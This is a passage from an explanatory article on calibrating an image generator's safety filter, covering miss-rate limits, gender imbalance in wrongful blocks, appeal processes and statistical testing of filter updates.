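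People may reasonably refuse to put a number on the harm of a deepfake. They can instead set a maximum miss rate for each type of request and choose the threshold that causes the fewest wrongful blocks while keeping misses below that limit. With a limit of 8%, the operator would have to reject the 0.6 threshold and test values between the two thresholds.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 makes wrongful blocks rarer but doesn't make the classifier less biased, as the share of wrongful blocks that fall on women's pictures rises from 75% to 80%. Comparing only wrongful blocks avoided per extra miss would favour relaxing the filter for men first, because each extra miss avoids 20 wrongful blocks for men and only 13 for women. If retraining could cut the wrongful-block rate for women to 1.5% at the 0.5 threshold without adding misses, the operator would get most of the benefit for women without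 the 175 extra misses.

### Error messages, appeals and repeat tests

Some wrongful blocks will remain, and users need to recognise them. An error message should identify the category and whether the request or the finished picture triggered the filter. If a dance teacher learns that the picture triggered it, she knows she isn't being accused of asking for pornography. The system should also notify her if it redrew the picture.

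An appeal should go to a person who judges the picture against the written rule. Overturned blocks are a good source of harmless pictures near the boundary, but reviewers can't calculate a false positive rate from appeals alone, so they should also judge a random sample of the other blocks. Corrected mistakes should go into the permanent test set to keep them from recurring, as pole dancers on Instagram reported they did. Appeals over edited photographs need more care, because the person appealing may not be the person in the photograph, and a reviewer can't tell from a picture whether that person consented.

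The EU provisions that Jarovsky quotes also require safeguards that correct "observed or reported misuse", so providers will have to tighten their filters as reports of misses come in. After each change, the operator should rerun the filter on the same matched harmless pictures and the same rule-breaking ones. OpenAI uses McNemar's test to compare versions on prompts designed to break its rules, and the method works as well on harmless ones. Suppose an update newly blocks 30 of 2,000 harmless pictures of women and newly passes 10 that the old version blocked. The test gives (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10, well above the 3.84 needed for significance. If the same update changes nothing for men, the operator should find the cause before releasing it.
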